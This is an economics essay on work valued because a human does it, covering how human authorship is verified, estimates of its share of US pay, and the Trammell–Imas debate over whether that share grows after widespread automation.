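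Those listeners might not have cared, or they might have felt cheated. We can't infer which from their listening, because they didn't know what they were choosing. Anyone who tries to measure the human premium from sales faces the same identification problem. If people can't tell human work from machine work, they will pay the same for both, however strongly they prefer one.

Honest artists lose money when buyers can't tell human work from AI work. Suppose buyers would pay $12 for a print they knew was human-made and $10 for an identical AI one. If half of the prints sold as human-made are really by AI, a buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only about $11. In general, if the human premium is *P* and a share *q* of sellers' claims are true, an honest artist can collect only *qP* of the premium. In this example, a certificate that everyone trusted would earn her another dollar a print,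 so it would be worth having if it cost less than that. Such a certificate becomes more valuable as fraud spreads and *q* falls.

### Proving that a human did it

Chess has one of the most developed systems for preventing players from getting computer help, because a player with a phone can beat the world champion. FIDE's rules for the match in Geneva require players to go through a security check before each game and ban phones from the playing area. A player may leave the venue during a game only with an arbiter, and the chief arbiter must be able to see into the player's rest area. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

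Online chess is much harder to police. Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for breaking its fair-play rules in June 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players, according to *Bears, Bullet, Brilliant* (2026), the company's monthly update. Some of these cases may not have involved a computer's help, since people also cheat in other ways. In *State of Chess*, the company says its monitoring tool, Proctor, has significantly reduced cheating. The company is assessing its own product, but its customers do seem to trust the games enough to keep playing.

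Authors and artists mostly rely on promises that a person made their work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, launched a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Writers declare that a human wrote the text, though they can use AI for minor help such as checking spelling, and readers can look the book up in a public register. The Guild doesn't monitor the writing, but a dishonest author risks embarrassment and a legal dispute over the mark. Those risks may deter an established novelist but not somebody who publishes 50 books a year under invented names.

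Cara, a website where artists show their portfolios, bans AI-generated pictures. McGurk and Khachaturov treat Cara as early evidence that human artists can form a separate market, but acknowledge that it doesn't yet show that buyers in that market will keep paying more.

Their paper, from May 2026, argues that governments should treat systems like these as infrastructure for workers rather than as labels for luxury goods. Even if buyers will pay a premium for human work, workers can't collect it unless buyers can verify who did the work. The paper predicts that rich buyers will at first rely on artists they know personally, and that certifying bodies and trusted brokers will take over as imitations improve and more people want proof.

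McGurk and Khachaturov don't think AI-detection software will solve the problem, since its reliability is disputed. Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching a tamper-evident history to a file, can record that someone used AI to edit a picture, but it can't show whether an artist's judgement shaped the result, which is what they think buyers are paying for. They want a certificate to specify who made the final decisions, who is legally responsible and which stages a machine handled. They also want workers to be able to take their certificates from one platform to another, and outside auditors to check any system that scores how "human" someone's work is.

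This is a sensible list, but some of the aims conflict. McGurk and Khachaturov oppose continuous monitoring because it would give employers even more control over workers. They would rather record only what is needed to support a claim. Chess organisers, though, get reliable results by watching players very closely in a single room for a few hours. A novelist works at home for two years, and the less of that work is recorded, the easier it is to cheat.

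Detailed certificates might also destroy the premium they are meant to protect. If even slight AI involvement puts buyers off, as it did with the art prints, an illustrator who reports that AI did the background will lose buyers and might do better with no certificate. A simple label for entirely human work would suit such buyers better, but it would exclude most illustrators if, as McGurk and Khachaturov expect, mixing human and AI work becomes normal.

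Verification also can't create a preference for human work if buyers don't have one. The game buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had perfectly reliable labels and still showed no detectable premium for human work. Where buyers do prefer human work, the platforms that issue certificates could keep much of the extra money, and low-paid care workers may be unable to afford certification. McGurk and Khachaturov raise both objections themselves and answer them with rules about portability and worker control that no government has yet tried.

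They expect verified human work to pay well for each piece but to support a limited number of workers, perhaps far too few to employ everyone whose ordinary office work AI makes cheap. Professional chess already looks like this. Verification is excellent and prize money for the best players is rising, but only 26 people won more than $100,000.

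## How much of today's economy is it?

Estimates of human-provenance work in the United States range from about 1% of the economy to nearly a third. Professional chess players, sprinters and tenors make up a tiny part of any economy. Most of the gap between estimates comes from a few very large occupations, such as nursing and teaching, in which people want a human for only some of the work.

### From entertainers to nurses and waiters

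The narrowest estimate, from Trammell's essay for Forethought, puts all of US arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1% of GDP, slightly less than mining, and the sector's wages at under 0.6% of GDP. In his interview with Imas and Trammell, Patel says workers receive about 60% of everything the economy pays out. On that basis, the sector's wages are at most about 1% of all pay (0.6 / 60).

This figure includes some work that has nothing to do with a human performer, since the sector also covers casinos, gyms, and people who sell tickets or mow golf courses. It leaves out priests and most film actors, who are counted in other sectors.

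Imas gives the broadest estimate. He counts education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which he writes together employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is about 31% of the roughly 163 million people in the US whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted as employed in the third quarter of 2026 (*Employed people by sex, occupation, class of worker, full- or part-time status*).

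The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) gives employment and average pay for about 830 occupations in May 2025, which allows a rough estimate of this work's share of pay. Seven of its 22 major groups resemble Imas's list: education, healthcare practitioners, healthcare support, food preparation and serving, personal care, community and social service, and arts and media. Together they have 48.5 million employees, close to his total, who earn about $2.98 trillion a year.

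The 155.5 million employees in the survey earn an average of $69,770, or about $10.85 trillion in total. The seven groups receive about 27% of this total. That is less than their share of workers because waiters, care aides and childcare workers earn so little.

Few people would count the whole 27% as human-provenance work, since the seven groups include nearly half a million dishwashers and more than 300,000 pharmacists. Imas claims that the human matters to the value of these services in general, but he doesn't claim this for every worker who helps provide them.

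### Adding up six kinds of worker

A more selective approach is to choose occupations in which buyers probably value the human and multiply the number of employees by their average pay. The table does this for athletes, performers, clergy, childcare workers, therapists and craft workers.

| Group | Employees | Average annual pay | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athletes | 15,070 | $206,180 | $3.1 billion |
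| Actors, dancers, musicians and singers | 99,310 | $118,210 | $11.7 billion |
| Clergy | 57,200 | $66,860 | $3.8 billion |
| Childcare workers | 518,910 | $35,030 | $18.2 billion |
| Talking therapists | 634,660 | $71,540 | $45.4 billion |
| Craft workers | 118,110 | $49,810 | $5.9 billion |
| Total | 1,443,260 | $61,070 | $88.1 billion |

The $88.1 billion is 0.8% of all pay, which totals $10.85 trillion. This share is no larger than Trammell's, even though it adds clergy, childcare and therapy to sport and music, partly because his figure covers everyone who works in the entertainment sector and this one includes only the sector's performers.

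The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes only hourly pay for actors, dancers and musicians, because they seldom work full time all year. The table counts them as working full time all year, so it probably overstates what they earn from these jobs.

The therapists counted here are marriage and family therapists, counselors for mental health and addiction, and clinical and counseling psychologists. In the official statistics, "therapists" means a different group of 816,170 people, most of whom are physical, occupational, respiratory or speech therapists. The total excludes this group because someone with a bad knee, for example, may like her physical therapist but mainly wants the knee to work. Including them would raise the total to about 1.6% of pay.

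The craft workers are craft artists, tailors and dressmakers, jewelers, and cabinetmakers. Cabinetmakers account for most of the group's total pay, and many of them make kitchen units for customers who don't care how much of the work a machine did. But craft is such a small part of the total that removing it would hardly change the result.

### Why 12% of occupations isn't 12% of pay

Friis and Riley's survey offers another way to choose the occupations. Its respondents found it morally repugnant to automate about 12% of 940 occupations. The survey doesn't weight occupations by size, so this figure isn't a share of the economy. Athletes count for as much as cashiers, although the US has about 200 times as many cashiers.

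Clergy, childcare workers, marriage and family therapists, athletes and administrative law judges are five of the occupations that qualified. They make up 0.5% of the occupations in the survey and together earn about $32 billion, or 0.3% of all pay. Cashiers alone earn more than three times as much, and according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people would accept more automation of cashiers' work than the technology yet allows.

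If the roughly 110 occupations had the same average wage bill as these five, together they would account for about 6.5% of all pay. This is a very rough guess, because five occupations are a small sample and one large occupation can change the total a lot. Elementary school teachers alone, for example, earn 0.9% of all pay. Even an exact figure would include some work that nobody buys, such as judges' rulings.

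### If only a fifth of a nurse's hours count

All of these figures count whole jobs, but a patient who wants a human to comfort her may not care whether a human updates her records. To correct for this, we can count only the part of each job that people want a human to do. If an occupation has *N* workers with average pay *w*, and people want a human for a fraction *f* of the workers' paid hours, it contributes *N* × *w* × *f*. The sum of these contributions divided by the national wage bill is the share of wages that goes to human-provenance work.

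Registered nurses show how much the correction can matter. The US has about 3.38 million of them, earning an average of $101,420, for a total of about $343 billion, or 3.2% of all pay nationally. That is nearly four times as much as all six groups in the table. If patients value the human in only a fifth of a nurse's hours, the amount falls to $69 billion, or 0.6% of all pay, which is still more than the total for athletes, performers, clergy, childcare workers and craft workers combined.

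Applying the same fraction to all seven broad groups reduces their share from 27% to about 5.5%. A tenth would give 2.7%, and half would give about 14%. The right fraction must vary a great deal between occupations, and is presumably close to zero for a dishwasher and much higher for a hospice chaplain.

The correction can also add work. Sales staff aren't in any of the seven groups, but some shoppers like dealing with a person. Sales workers receive 6.8% of all pay, so if customers valued the human in a tenth of their hours, that would add about 0.7% of all pay, almost as much as the six groups in the table. A small part of a large occupation can account for more pay than the whole of a small one like professional sport.

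Counting hours also has problems. A frightened patient may need company for ten minutes at three in the morning, and the hospital can provide it only if somebody is on duty all night. Most of that shift might be waiting or work a machine could do, but the hospital pays for all of it because the patient prefers a human. The calculation also treats every hour of a nurse's shift as equally valuable, though the hour in which she tells a family about a death may matter far more to them than the others.

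### Missing priests, nannies and football stars

The official survey leaves out many people who do this kind of work. It covers only employees, but the self-employed held 9.8 million of the 170.3 million US jobs in 2025, or 5.8%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Musicians, potters and private therapists are probably more likely than most workers to be self-employed. The survey also excludes anyone employed by a private household, such as a nanny.

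Clergy show how large the gap can be. Data USA's *Clergy*, a page on a website that presents public statistics, counts 474,128 of them in 2024, more than eight times as many as the employer survey. This is probably mainly because the survey draws its sample from unemployment insurance records, and American churches generally don't have to take part in that insurance. At Data USA's average wage of $54,868, clergy would earn $26 billion in total instead of $3.8 billion, which would raise the six groups' share from 0.8% to about 1%.

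The survey also seems to miss most of what sports stars earn. Its figures imply that all American athletes together make $3.1 billion, but the National Football League alone had a salary cap of about $279 million for each of its 32 clubs in 2025, or nearly $9 billion in total. The survey leaves out royalties, sponsorship and many bonuses too. But even if athletes and performers earned five times as much as the table shows, the six groups would still receive only about 1.4% of all pay.

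Volunteers don't appear in any of these figures, because measures based on wages count unpaid work as zero. Yet visiting the sick, coaching children's teams and singing in church choirs are some of the clearest examples of work valued because a human does it, and they are worth a lot to the people who benefit.

Some errors make this work's share of wages look too large instead. For most occupations, the survey calculates annual pay by assuming that everyone works 2,080 hours a year. This overstates the earnings of part-time workers, who are common in childcare and restaurants. It also overstates the national wage bill, but probably by a smaller proportion.

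### Measuring what buyers would pay, task by task

The main uncertainty is how much of each job people want a human to do, and better employment figures would not settle it. The one-fifth share used for nurses is only an illustration. Imas told Patel that economists need "a Manhattan Project for data" and complained that the O\*NET database of job tasks is low quality and rarely updated. Even a perfect list of tasks would not show which ones customers want a human to do.

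Imas proposes using conjoint analysis to price the human's part in a service, task by task. Participants make many choices between versions of the service that differ in several features, including price, and the researcher uses those choices to estimate how much each feature is worth to them.

Suppose patients choose between medical appointments handled entirely by a machine and ones where a human takes the history, explains the diagnosis or fills in the insurance forms. If patients would pay $20 more for a human to explain the diagnosis but nothing extra for a human to fill in the forms, only the explanation counts as human-provenance work. Repeating this comparison for the main tasks in large occupations would replace the guessed fractions with measured ones.

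Imas would also measure how readily people switch from a human to a machine as the human's price rises. A patient might pay $20 more for a human explanation but not $200. Without that measurement, we can't tell how much of the work would survive if human labour became much more expensive than machine labour.

Wage figures measure how much work people want from humans, and can greatly exceed what people would pay for the human element alone. If a patient would pay $100 for a machine's explanation and $120 for a human's, the human premium is $20, but a calculation based on wages would count everything the human earns for that task.

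Many people who receive these services also don't pay for them directly. About 1.2 million of the 1.4 million elementary school teachers in the US work in the public sector, and insurers or the government pay for most nursing. A researcher could ask parents what a human teacher is worth to them, but the school district decides whether to employ one, and it answers to taxpayers as well as parents. Hypothetical choices may also overstate the premium, as they seem to for stories and games, so participants in the best version of the study would have to pay for one of the options they chose.

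Until such data exist, a low or middle single-digit percentage seems more reasonable than either extreme. The 1% estimates leave out nurses and teachers, although some of what they do is very likely human-provenance work. The estimates near a third count every hour of every job they include, even time spent on tasks such as washing dishes.

| Estimate | What it counts | Share of the US economy |
|---|---|---|
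| Narrow | The arts, entertainment and recreation sector | 1.1% of GDP, or at most about 1% of pay |
| Middle, counting whole jobs | Athletes, performers, clergy, childcare workers, talking therapists and craft workers | 0.8% of pay, or about 1% with the missing clergy |
| Middle, counting tasks | A fifth of the work in seven broad groups, including health, education and hospitality | About 5.5% of pay |
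| Broad | All the work in those seven groups, or in Imas's similar categories | About 27% of pay, or 31% of workers |

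## How large could its share become after automation?

Work valued because a human performs it probably accounts for a few percent of all pay in the US today. After widespread automation, it could take up nearly all of people's spending or almost none of it. The outcome depends mostly on whether machines keep producing new things that people want.

### Spending, the labour share and typical pay

A forecast about this work can refer to several quantities, which can move in opposite directions. For example, workers in a country with an income of 100 might earn 60, including 5 from human-provenance work. If machines then take over all the other work, income rises to 1,000, and people spend a fifth of it on human-provenance work, workers earn 200. Human-provenance work has grown from 5% to 20% of income and average pay has more than tripled, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 20%.

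In the same example, human-provenance work grows from 8% of all pay to 100%, because people are no longer paid to do anything else. Predicting that this work will make up most of whatever paid work remains is therefore much safer than predicting that it will make up most of the economy.

Typical pay could fall even if average pay rose. If a few stars earned 150 of the 200, everyone else would share 50, less than the 60 workers earned before. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell considers a future like this, in which only a few top entertainers keep the labour share from vanishing. He expects the labour share to approach zero in the long run, but takes no position on whether wages will rise in absolute terms.

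Official figures show that the labour share in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, but real wages grew over the longer period from 1954 to 2019. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) try to explain how both could happen.

### Why haircuts get dearer

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol explained why some services keep rising in price, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose a worker can either sew ten shirts or give ten haircuts in a day, so a shirt costs as much as a haircut. New machines then let her make 100 shirts a day, but she can still give only ten haircuts. Barbershops have to match what the factory pays or lose their staff, so a haircut now costs as much as ten shirts.

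If a haircut and a shirt start at the same price and a haircut later costs ten times as much as a shirt, the effect on spending depends on how many haircuts people still buy. If they keep buying one haircut for every shirt, haircuts rise from half of their spending on the two to 91%. If they buy only a tenth as many haircuts per shirt, the share stays at half. Cost disease therefore raises a service's share of spending only if people are reluctant to buy less of the service as its relative price rises.

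Hairdressing has resisted automation because machines are bad at it, while opera singing could resist it permanently because audiences want a human performer. Imas thinks both kinds of resistance would affect spending in much the same way. He sees Baumol's cost disease as good news for workers because, as machine-made goods become cheap, spending and jobs move to the services that stay expensive.

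The economists Jones and Tonetti make a related argument about "weak links", the slow tasks that hold back everything else. They estimate that if no further tasks had been automated after 1950, 87% of the growth in private businesses' productivity up to 2023 would have disappeared. Faster machines for the tasks already automated would have achieved little. But a task can only hold back production that depends on it. A car factory may need human inspectors until machines can inspect cars, but its output doesn't depend on the supply of human singers. Human-provenance work can therefore stay scarce without slowing the production of anything else.

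### What people buy as they get richer

Rising incomes can also shift spending, even when relative prices stay the same. Income elasticity is the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. Food has a low income elasticity because people can eat only so much. A product whose income elasticity is above 1 takes a growing share of spending as people get richer.

If the elasticity stays at *η* while income grows by a factor of *g*, the product's share of spending is multiplied by *g*^(*η* − 1). Suppose human-provenance work starts at 5% of spending and incomes grow tenfold. Its share would rise to about 8% with an elasticity of 1.2, and to about 16% with an elasticity of 1.5. Nobody has measured the actual elasticity, and Imas told Patel that economists lack good data on how demand responds even for ordinary products.

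The best evidence that income matters is about much broader categories. In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) studied how economies move from farming to manufacturing and then to services, using data from 39 countries since the Second World War and household surveys from the United States and India. They found that the effect of rising income on the shift towards services didn't level off, although many earlier models assumed that it fades once people are fairly rich.

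Imas cites their finding that income effects account for over 75% of this shift, with changes in relative prices explaining the rest. That figure comes from a 2019 draft. A 2020 draft has "over 73%", Lashkari's website has "over 80%", and the published abstract has only "the bulk". In the drafts, the percentage is a share of the job movement that the model predicts, which differs somewhat from the movement that occurred. The economist Timo Boppart used a different model and found that income and prices mattered about equally. Income effects are clearly important, but the 75% figure is imprecise.

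A more serious problem for Imas is that Comin and colleagues divide the economy into agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include nursing and restaurants, but also banking, software and streaming. People buy more services as they get richer, but this doesn't show that they want humans to provide them.

In his essay, Imas fills this gap with the taste for exclusivity that he found in his experiments. People can still compare themselves with each other however rich they all become, so he expects this taste to keep growing with income and to raise demand for human-made things. He also points out that the richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio is much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

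That pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't measure how much rich households spend on work they value because a human performs it. Official figures for entertainment include televisions as well as concerts, and parents pay for private schools partly to get better results. Until machines can teach as well as people, spending on teachers will reflect both a preference for humans and the lack of an alternative.

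### How a mild preference could take over the economy

Trammell doubts that human-provenance work will keep the labour share high, but he begins with a model in which it does. A person's satisfaction, *u*, depends on the amount of machine-made goods she has, *K*, and the amount of human work she buys, *L*:

*u* = 10(1 − e^−*K*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

Machine-made goods can never give her more than 10 units of satisfaction, however many she has, and human work can never give her more than 1. She could live quite happily without human work. But machines can multiply much faster than people can, so *K* grows while *L* stays at 1.

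In a competitive market, the price of each good is proportional to the satisfaction that one more unit would bring. That is 10e^−*K* for machine-made goods and e^−*L* for human work. Multiplying each price by the quantity gives the amount people spend, so the share of spending that goes to human work is

*L*e^−*L* / (*L*e^−*L* + 10*K*e^−*K*)

| Machine-made goods, *K* | Spending on them | Spending on human work | Human share |
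|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.68 | 0.37 | 9% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.37 | 99% |

Human work's share grows in this example because people already have enough of everything else, not because they come to like human work more. Between *K* = 5 and *K* = 10, the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, but their price falls by over 99%, so they make up almost none of total spending. Since machines do all other work, the last column is also the labour share of people's consumption.

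Human work is also a luxury in this model. At the prices that hold when *K* is 5, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none of it. A person with an average budget spends 52% of that budget on human work, and the share approaches five-sixths for the very rich.

Trammell thinks standard economic models make this outcome look less likely than it is. They usually combine everything into a single kind of "output", which people can either consume or turn into new machines. In such a model, workers keep a large share of income only if making machines requires them too. He suggests modelling consumer goods and machines separately. If each robot can build *A* new robots a year, a fraction *s* of robots do so and a fraction *δ* wear out each year, the number of robots grows at a rate of *sA* − *δ* a year without human help. Human concert performers could still be scarce, however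 fast the number of robots grew.

The result depends on the limit of 10. Trammell finds such a limit plausible for any fixed list of products. Someone with a warehouse full of cars, clothes and perfect food would rather have one concert ticket than a second warehouse. But he doesn't think the list will stay fixed.

### If machines keep inventing new goods

Trammell's second model replaces the fixed limit with a number, *N*, that rises as people or machines invent new products:

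*u* = *N*(1 − e^−*K*/*N*) + (1 − e^−*L*)

One more unit of machine-made goods now adds e^−*K*/*N*. If *N* always equals *K*, that amount stays at e^−1 however large *K* gets. With *L* still at 1, the human share of spending is 1/(1 + *K*).

| *K* | Human share if *N* = *K* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |

The amount of human work and the satisfaction it brings are the same in every row. The work's share shrinks because people have found many other things they want to buy.

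The outcome is very sensitive to the pace of invention. If *K* grew from 100 to 10,000, *N* would have to grow about 55-fold, from roughly 18 to 979, for human work to stay at half of spending throughout. The human share would fall if *N* grew faster and rise if it grew more slowly. For Trammell to be right, invention has to come fairly close to keeping pace with production for a very long time.

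He offers history as evidence that they will. In Mongolia in the year 1000, few people sang for a living, and most produced goods such as horses, cheese and yurts. A local economist might have reasoned that people would produce these goods more efficiently until everyone had enough, while a song would always need a singer, so singers would end up with nearly all of Mongolia's income. A thousand years later, singers still earn a negligible share, because people invented new goods, such as cars and smartphones, that no number of horses can replace.

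Trammell's other example is Coca-Cola. If the only alternative had been 7Up, and producers had made more and more of it, people would have tired of 7Up and Coke would have taken a growing share of soft drink spending. Instead, other companies kept inventing new drinks. Coca-Cola Original's share of US soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today, even though its maker is the only company that can supply it.

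Coke shows that a distinctive identity doesn't protect a product from competition. But a drinker who switches to another soda still gets something sweet and fizzy, while a parishioner who wants absolution can't switch in the same way. The Mongolian example is weak for a different reason, because it counts only singers. Teaching and nursing have grown into enormous occupations. Trammell attributes this growth to machines being unable to do the work. He may be right, but then we can learn little from the past about how people will choose once machines can do it.

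Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, studied the opposing effects of new technology and consumer preferences on the labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers. He calculated how much of the price of each product in the United States goes to workers anywhere in its supply chain. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive products, so economic growth by itself should have raised the labour share. Instead, the labour share was fairly stable until about 1980 and then declined.

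Hubmer attributes the decline to firms replacing workers with equipment as it became cheaper. In a 2018 draft, he reports that the price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by about 3% a year before 1982 and about 6% a year afterwards. Until the early 1980s, richer households' taste for labour-intensive products offset the effect of better machines.

Trammell takes this to show that invention can outweigh the effect of rising incomes. He thinks the new equipment mattered because people kept finding new uses for it. Imas emphasises that the taste for labour-intensive products is real and persistent. The data support both views, but they are weaker evidence about human-provenance work, because a product can be labour-intensive even when no customer cares who made it, as with most legal paperwork. The decline itself is also disputed. Imas told Patel that changes in accounting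 might explain it.

### Time spent with people

Even a free performance costs the audience an evening. Trammell expects this cost to rise as machines offer better ways to spend the time. He shows how with another version of the model, in which *L* is the fraction of her time that a person spends on human-provided experiences and *N* is the quality of what machines offer:

*u* = (1 − *L*)*N*(1 − e^−*K*) + *L*

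Giving all her time to people brings her 1 unit of satisfaction, and giving it all to machines brings *N*(1 − e^−*K*). Once the machine total exceeds 1, she does best to spend no time on human performers, even if they charge nothing. The same applies to other things people have in limited amounts. A meal cooked by a human uses up appetite that a better meal could have satisfied, and a handmade chair takes up space in the living room.

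In the model, people choose all of one or all of the other, but most people like variety and would presumably still see a play occasionally. The model also assumes that contact with a human competes with better uses of time. That seems right for a mediocre concert, but a dying patient who wants company isn't giving up anything she would rather do, and childcare frees time for the parents who pay for it. The argument from time is therefore stronger for entertainment than for care.

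One way around the problem would be to add a little human work to a mostly machine-made product, such as having a person add a pinch of salt to a meal cooked by a robot. Trammell doubts this would satisfy anyone's wish for a human touch. It would also support very few jobs.

### Beaches, lawsuits and rockets

Things other than human work will also stay scarce, and they could become more valuable for the same reason it could. Trammell lists natural beaches, historical artefacts, raw materials, clear flight paths for private jets, patented products, and new inventions that nobody can mass-produce yet.

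We can add them to his first model by supposing that people value access to beaches exactly as they value human work, and that the amount available also stays at 1. At *K* = 10, human work's share is then about 50% instead of 99%. With nine such goods, it would be 10%. If people have had enough of mass-produced goods, the main beneficiaries might therefore be landowners.

The demand for spending on contests may also never run out. The outcome of a lawsuit, an advertising campaign or a war often depends on how much each side spends compared with its opponent, so each side still wants to keep up if everyone's resources double. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity of these resources halves their price, so their share of spending stays constant. That constant share would be enough to stop human work from taking over the economy, but it wouldn't push human work's share to zero.

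Some contests could absorb a growing share of income and others a shrinking one. Trammell suggests that once both sides in a lawsuit have excellent lawyers, the evidence decides the case and further spending is useless. In a war, the larger force might become almost certain to win, so each side would have a reason to spend everything it could. But governments can agree to limit military spending, and people who care about the rest of the economy would have a strong reason to make them do so.

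Imas expects the desire for status to support human work, but Trammell thinks it could undermine it. Rich people can show off by owning an impressive business instead of hiring an entourage. He suspects this is partly why Elon Musk founded SpaceX and Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin. People who compete for status by investing keep more of their wealth than those who compete by hiring musicians, so in the long run the investors would own most of the economy and their tastes would determine what it produced.

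Status is one reason a person might always want more of what machines can provide. Trammell also mentions people who want to live much longer and philanthropists who want to create as many happy artificial minds as possible. Even a few such people could eventually hold most of the world's wealth if they saved far more than everyone else.

In their conversation with Patel, Imas replied that rich industrialists have usually ended up buying things and building libraries. Trammell answered that they died, and their heirs or foundations spent the money. Imas accepted that much of his own argument would change if people could live forever. This part of Trammell's case therefore depends on a rather specific future, with no heavy taxes on wealth and either very long lives or reliable trusts. Trammell's argument about new goods doesn't depend on these conditions.

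### The exchange between Imas and Trammell

Trammell published his essay in March 2026, and Imas responded to it at the end of his own. Imas has since said he joined Google DeepMind to study the economics of AGI, and Patel introduced him as its Director of AGI Economics. The company has an interest in the public believing that AI will leave people with good jobs, but readers can judge Imas's argument without relying on his authority.

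Imas began by narrowing his claim to a prediction that as AI makes ordinary goods cheap, spending and employment in rich countries will move towards the relational sector. He wasn't arguing that the labour share must rise or even stay where it is. He presented Trammell's question, about the labour share in the very long run, as a separate one.

But Imas also wrote that labour would remain "a substantial share of the overall economy", which Trammell denies. When Trammell pointed out that the two seemed to be answering the same question, Imas agreed that he had overstated the difference.

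Imas suggested looking at today's billionaires, who buy handmade clothes, original art and food picked and prepared by hand, rather than at the decline of nineteenth-century artisans, whose customers were mostly poor.

Trammell replied that comparing rich and poor people today leaves out goods that nobody has invented yet. In the Middle Ages, the rich spent more than the poor on human performers, so someone studying their habits would have predicted that a much richer society would spend a great deal on minstrels. Yet an American with an income of $40,000 a year buys recorded music, a car and a phone, and may spend a smaller share on human performers than a medieval lord did. By the same reasoning, ordinary people in the future could be richer than today's billionaires and still spend less of their income on human work.

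Imas answered that medieval lords had no automated alternatives, whereas today's rich have them and still spend heavily on other people. He also expected many new products to involve humans. Trammell had already argued in his essay that far fewer such products are possible, because human abilities limit them, while superintelligent machines could make an almost unlimited range of things.

Trammell's argument is stronger on this point. Billionaires have turned down today's machines, but that is weak evidence of how they would respond to future ones. A billionaire who hires a human tutor for her children may simply want the best tutor available. Trammell's reply shows that today's spending is a poor guide to the future, but not that the new goods will draw money away from human work. For that second claim, he relies on the history of singers and soft drinks.

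Imas's strongest reply was that performers are the wrong example. He argued that once machines do the rest of a doctor's or teacher's job, people will pay for it mainly because of the human contact. Trammell conceded that if medicine and coffee are partly relational, spending on relational goods may have risen over the centuries and could keep rising.

Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much of their care and education people would still want from humans if machines were better at providing it. Trammell's history of performers is a good guide if people would want very little. If they would want a lot, human-provenance work starts from a much larger base, and Trammell's argument from time costs applies to less of it. Neither economist has the data to settle this.

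### Would "nostalgic jobs" pay a living wage?

In a paper written in 2022, Korinek and Juelfs ask whether what they call "nostalgic jobs" would support the people who need them. Korinek now leads research at Anthropic, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026).

They doubted that the preference for humans would last, but Imas gave Patel a reason to think it will. He argued that people who want human company are more likely to find a partner and have children than those content with machines, so evolution should favour them. He added that he wasn't making a prediction. Even if he is right, evolution takes many generations, and preferences can change within a few years.

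Even a lasting preference for human work might not keep pay high. In most jobs, the cost of a machine that can do the work limits pay. Korinek and Juelfs show that if this cost halves every two years, a machine that costs a billion dollars will cost a thousand dollars after about 40 years. This limit doesn't apply to nostalgic jobs, but competition from other people could still lower their pay.

Suppose a town has work for 50 musicians and carers, and 1,000 people who have lost other jobs. If anyone can do the work, the 1,000 will underbid each other until the pay is very low. Korinek and Juelfs call labour "weakly redundant" if the market wage falls below what a person needs to survive, and they point out that this can happen even when some jobs remain that only humans can do. Musicians with rare talent might still do well. Many more people can do most care work, so its pay depends on how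 fast demand grows compared with the number of people looking for work.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) uses a growth model to examine what happens to labour income as 1 − *β*, the share of tasks for which humans are essential, shrinks to zero. The shrinking share pushes labour income down, while technology that makes people more productive at the remaining tasks pushes it up. If buyers insist on humans for some tasks, 1 − *β* will stop shrinking before it reaches zero. Some work will then remain for people, but how much they earn from it will still depend on what buyers will pay.

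Demand also depends on how income is distributed. Korinek and Juelfs note that people could pay for human services with income from capital or government benefits, so demand needn't collapse when wages do. It would be much weaker if a few people owned all the machines, because a rich family needs only a few nannies, even if it can afford thousands.

### A machine economy that doesn't buy from people

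Patel raised a broader objection with Imas, which was that only humans want a human barista. People will spend some of their money on each other's work and some on machine-made goods, but the machines that build factories and do research have no reason to buy anything from people. Money would keep flowing out of the human economy, which would become an ever smaller share of the whole.

Korinek and Juelfs show that an economy could keep growing without human customers, because machines can produce goods for use by other machines. They therefore reject the common argument that businesses will always need people to buy their products. In such an economy, server farms could replace farms that grow food for people.

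The objection is weaker than it sounds as long as humans own the machines, because the money a person pays for a robot-built car goes to the robots' owners, who can spend it on nurses and concerts. Trillions of robots could also account for less spending than a few billion people if each robot's value fell far enough. Patel pointed out that the world's stock of transistors has grown perhaps a trillionfold while computing's share of the economy has fallen, because each transistor became so much less valuable.

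Patel's objection holds if the owners prefer to reinvest almost everything, or if machines come to own themselves. Mark Zuckerberg may hire martial arts instructors, but Patel noted that most of his wealth stays in Meta, which spends its money on data centres. Imas expects the return on such investments to fall if people have enough of what machines make, which would encourage the owners to spend more. That depends on whether machines keep inventing things that people want. As for machines that own themselves, Imas said he had no reason to think that an AI with its own interests would prefer dealing with humans.

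Household spending can also shift towards human services faster than the economy does. *Two Types of Tertiarization* (2026) finds that services' share of household demand rises more with income than their share of the economy. The two shares would be equal if a country's own households were the only final buyers. In an economy that invested most of its income in new machines, households might spend half their budgets on human-provenance work while it remained a small part of GDP.

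### What would tell the forecasts apart?

Comparing households with the same real income in different years would help us choose between Trammell's and Imas's forecasts. Comparing richer and poorer households at one time wouldn't, because both forecasts expect richer people to spend more on human work. Suppose a household with an income of $200,000 in today's money spends 10% of it on human-provenance work in 2026. If a household with the same real income spends 6% in 2040, when many more machine-made products are available, new goods are probably drawing spending away from human work, as Trammell predicts. If it still spends 10% or more, Imas's forecast looks better. Statisticians would first have to separate the human part of each service from the rest.

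The most informative cases will be services for which people can already buy a good machine alternative, which may soon include medical diagnosis. For Imas to be right, many patients must keep paying for a doctor's explanation even when it costs many times as much as the machine's. The time people spend matters as well as the money, because Trammell predicts that they will spend less of their time with human performers even when tickets are cheap.

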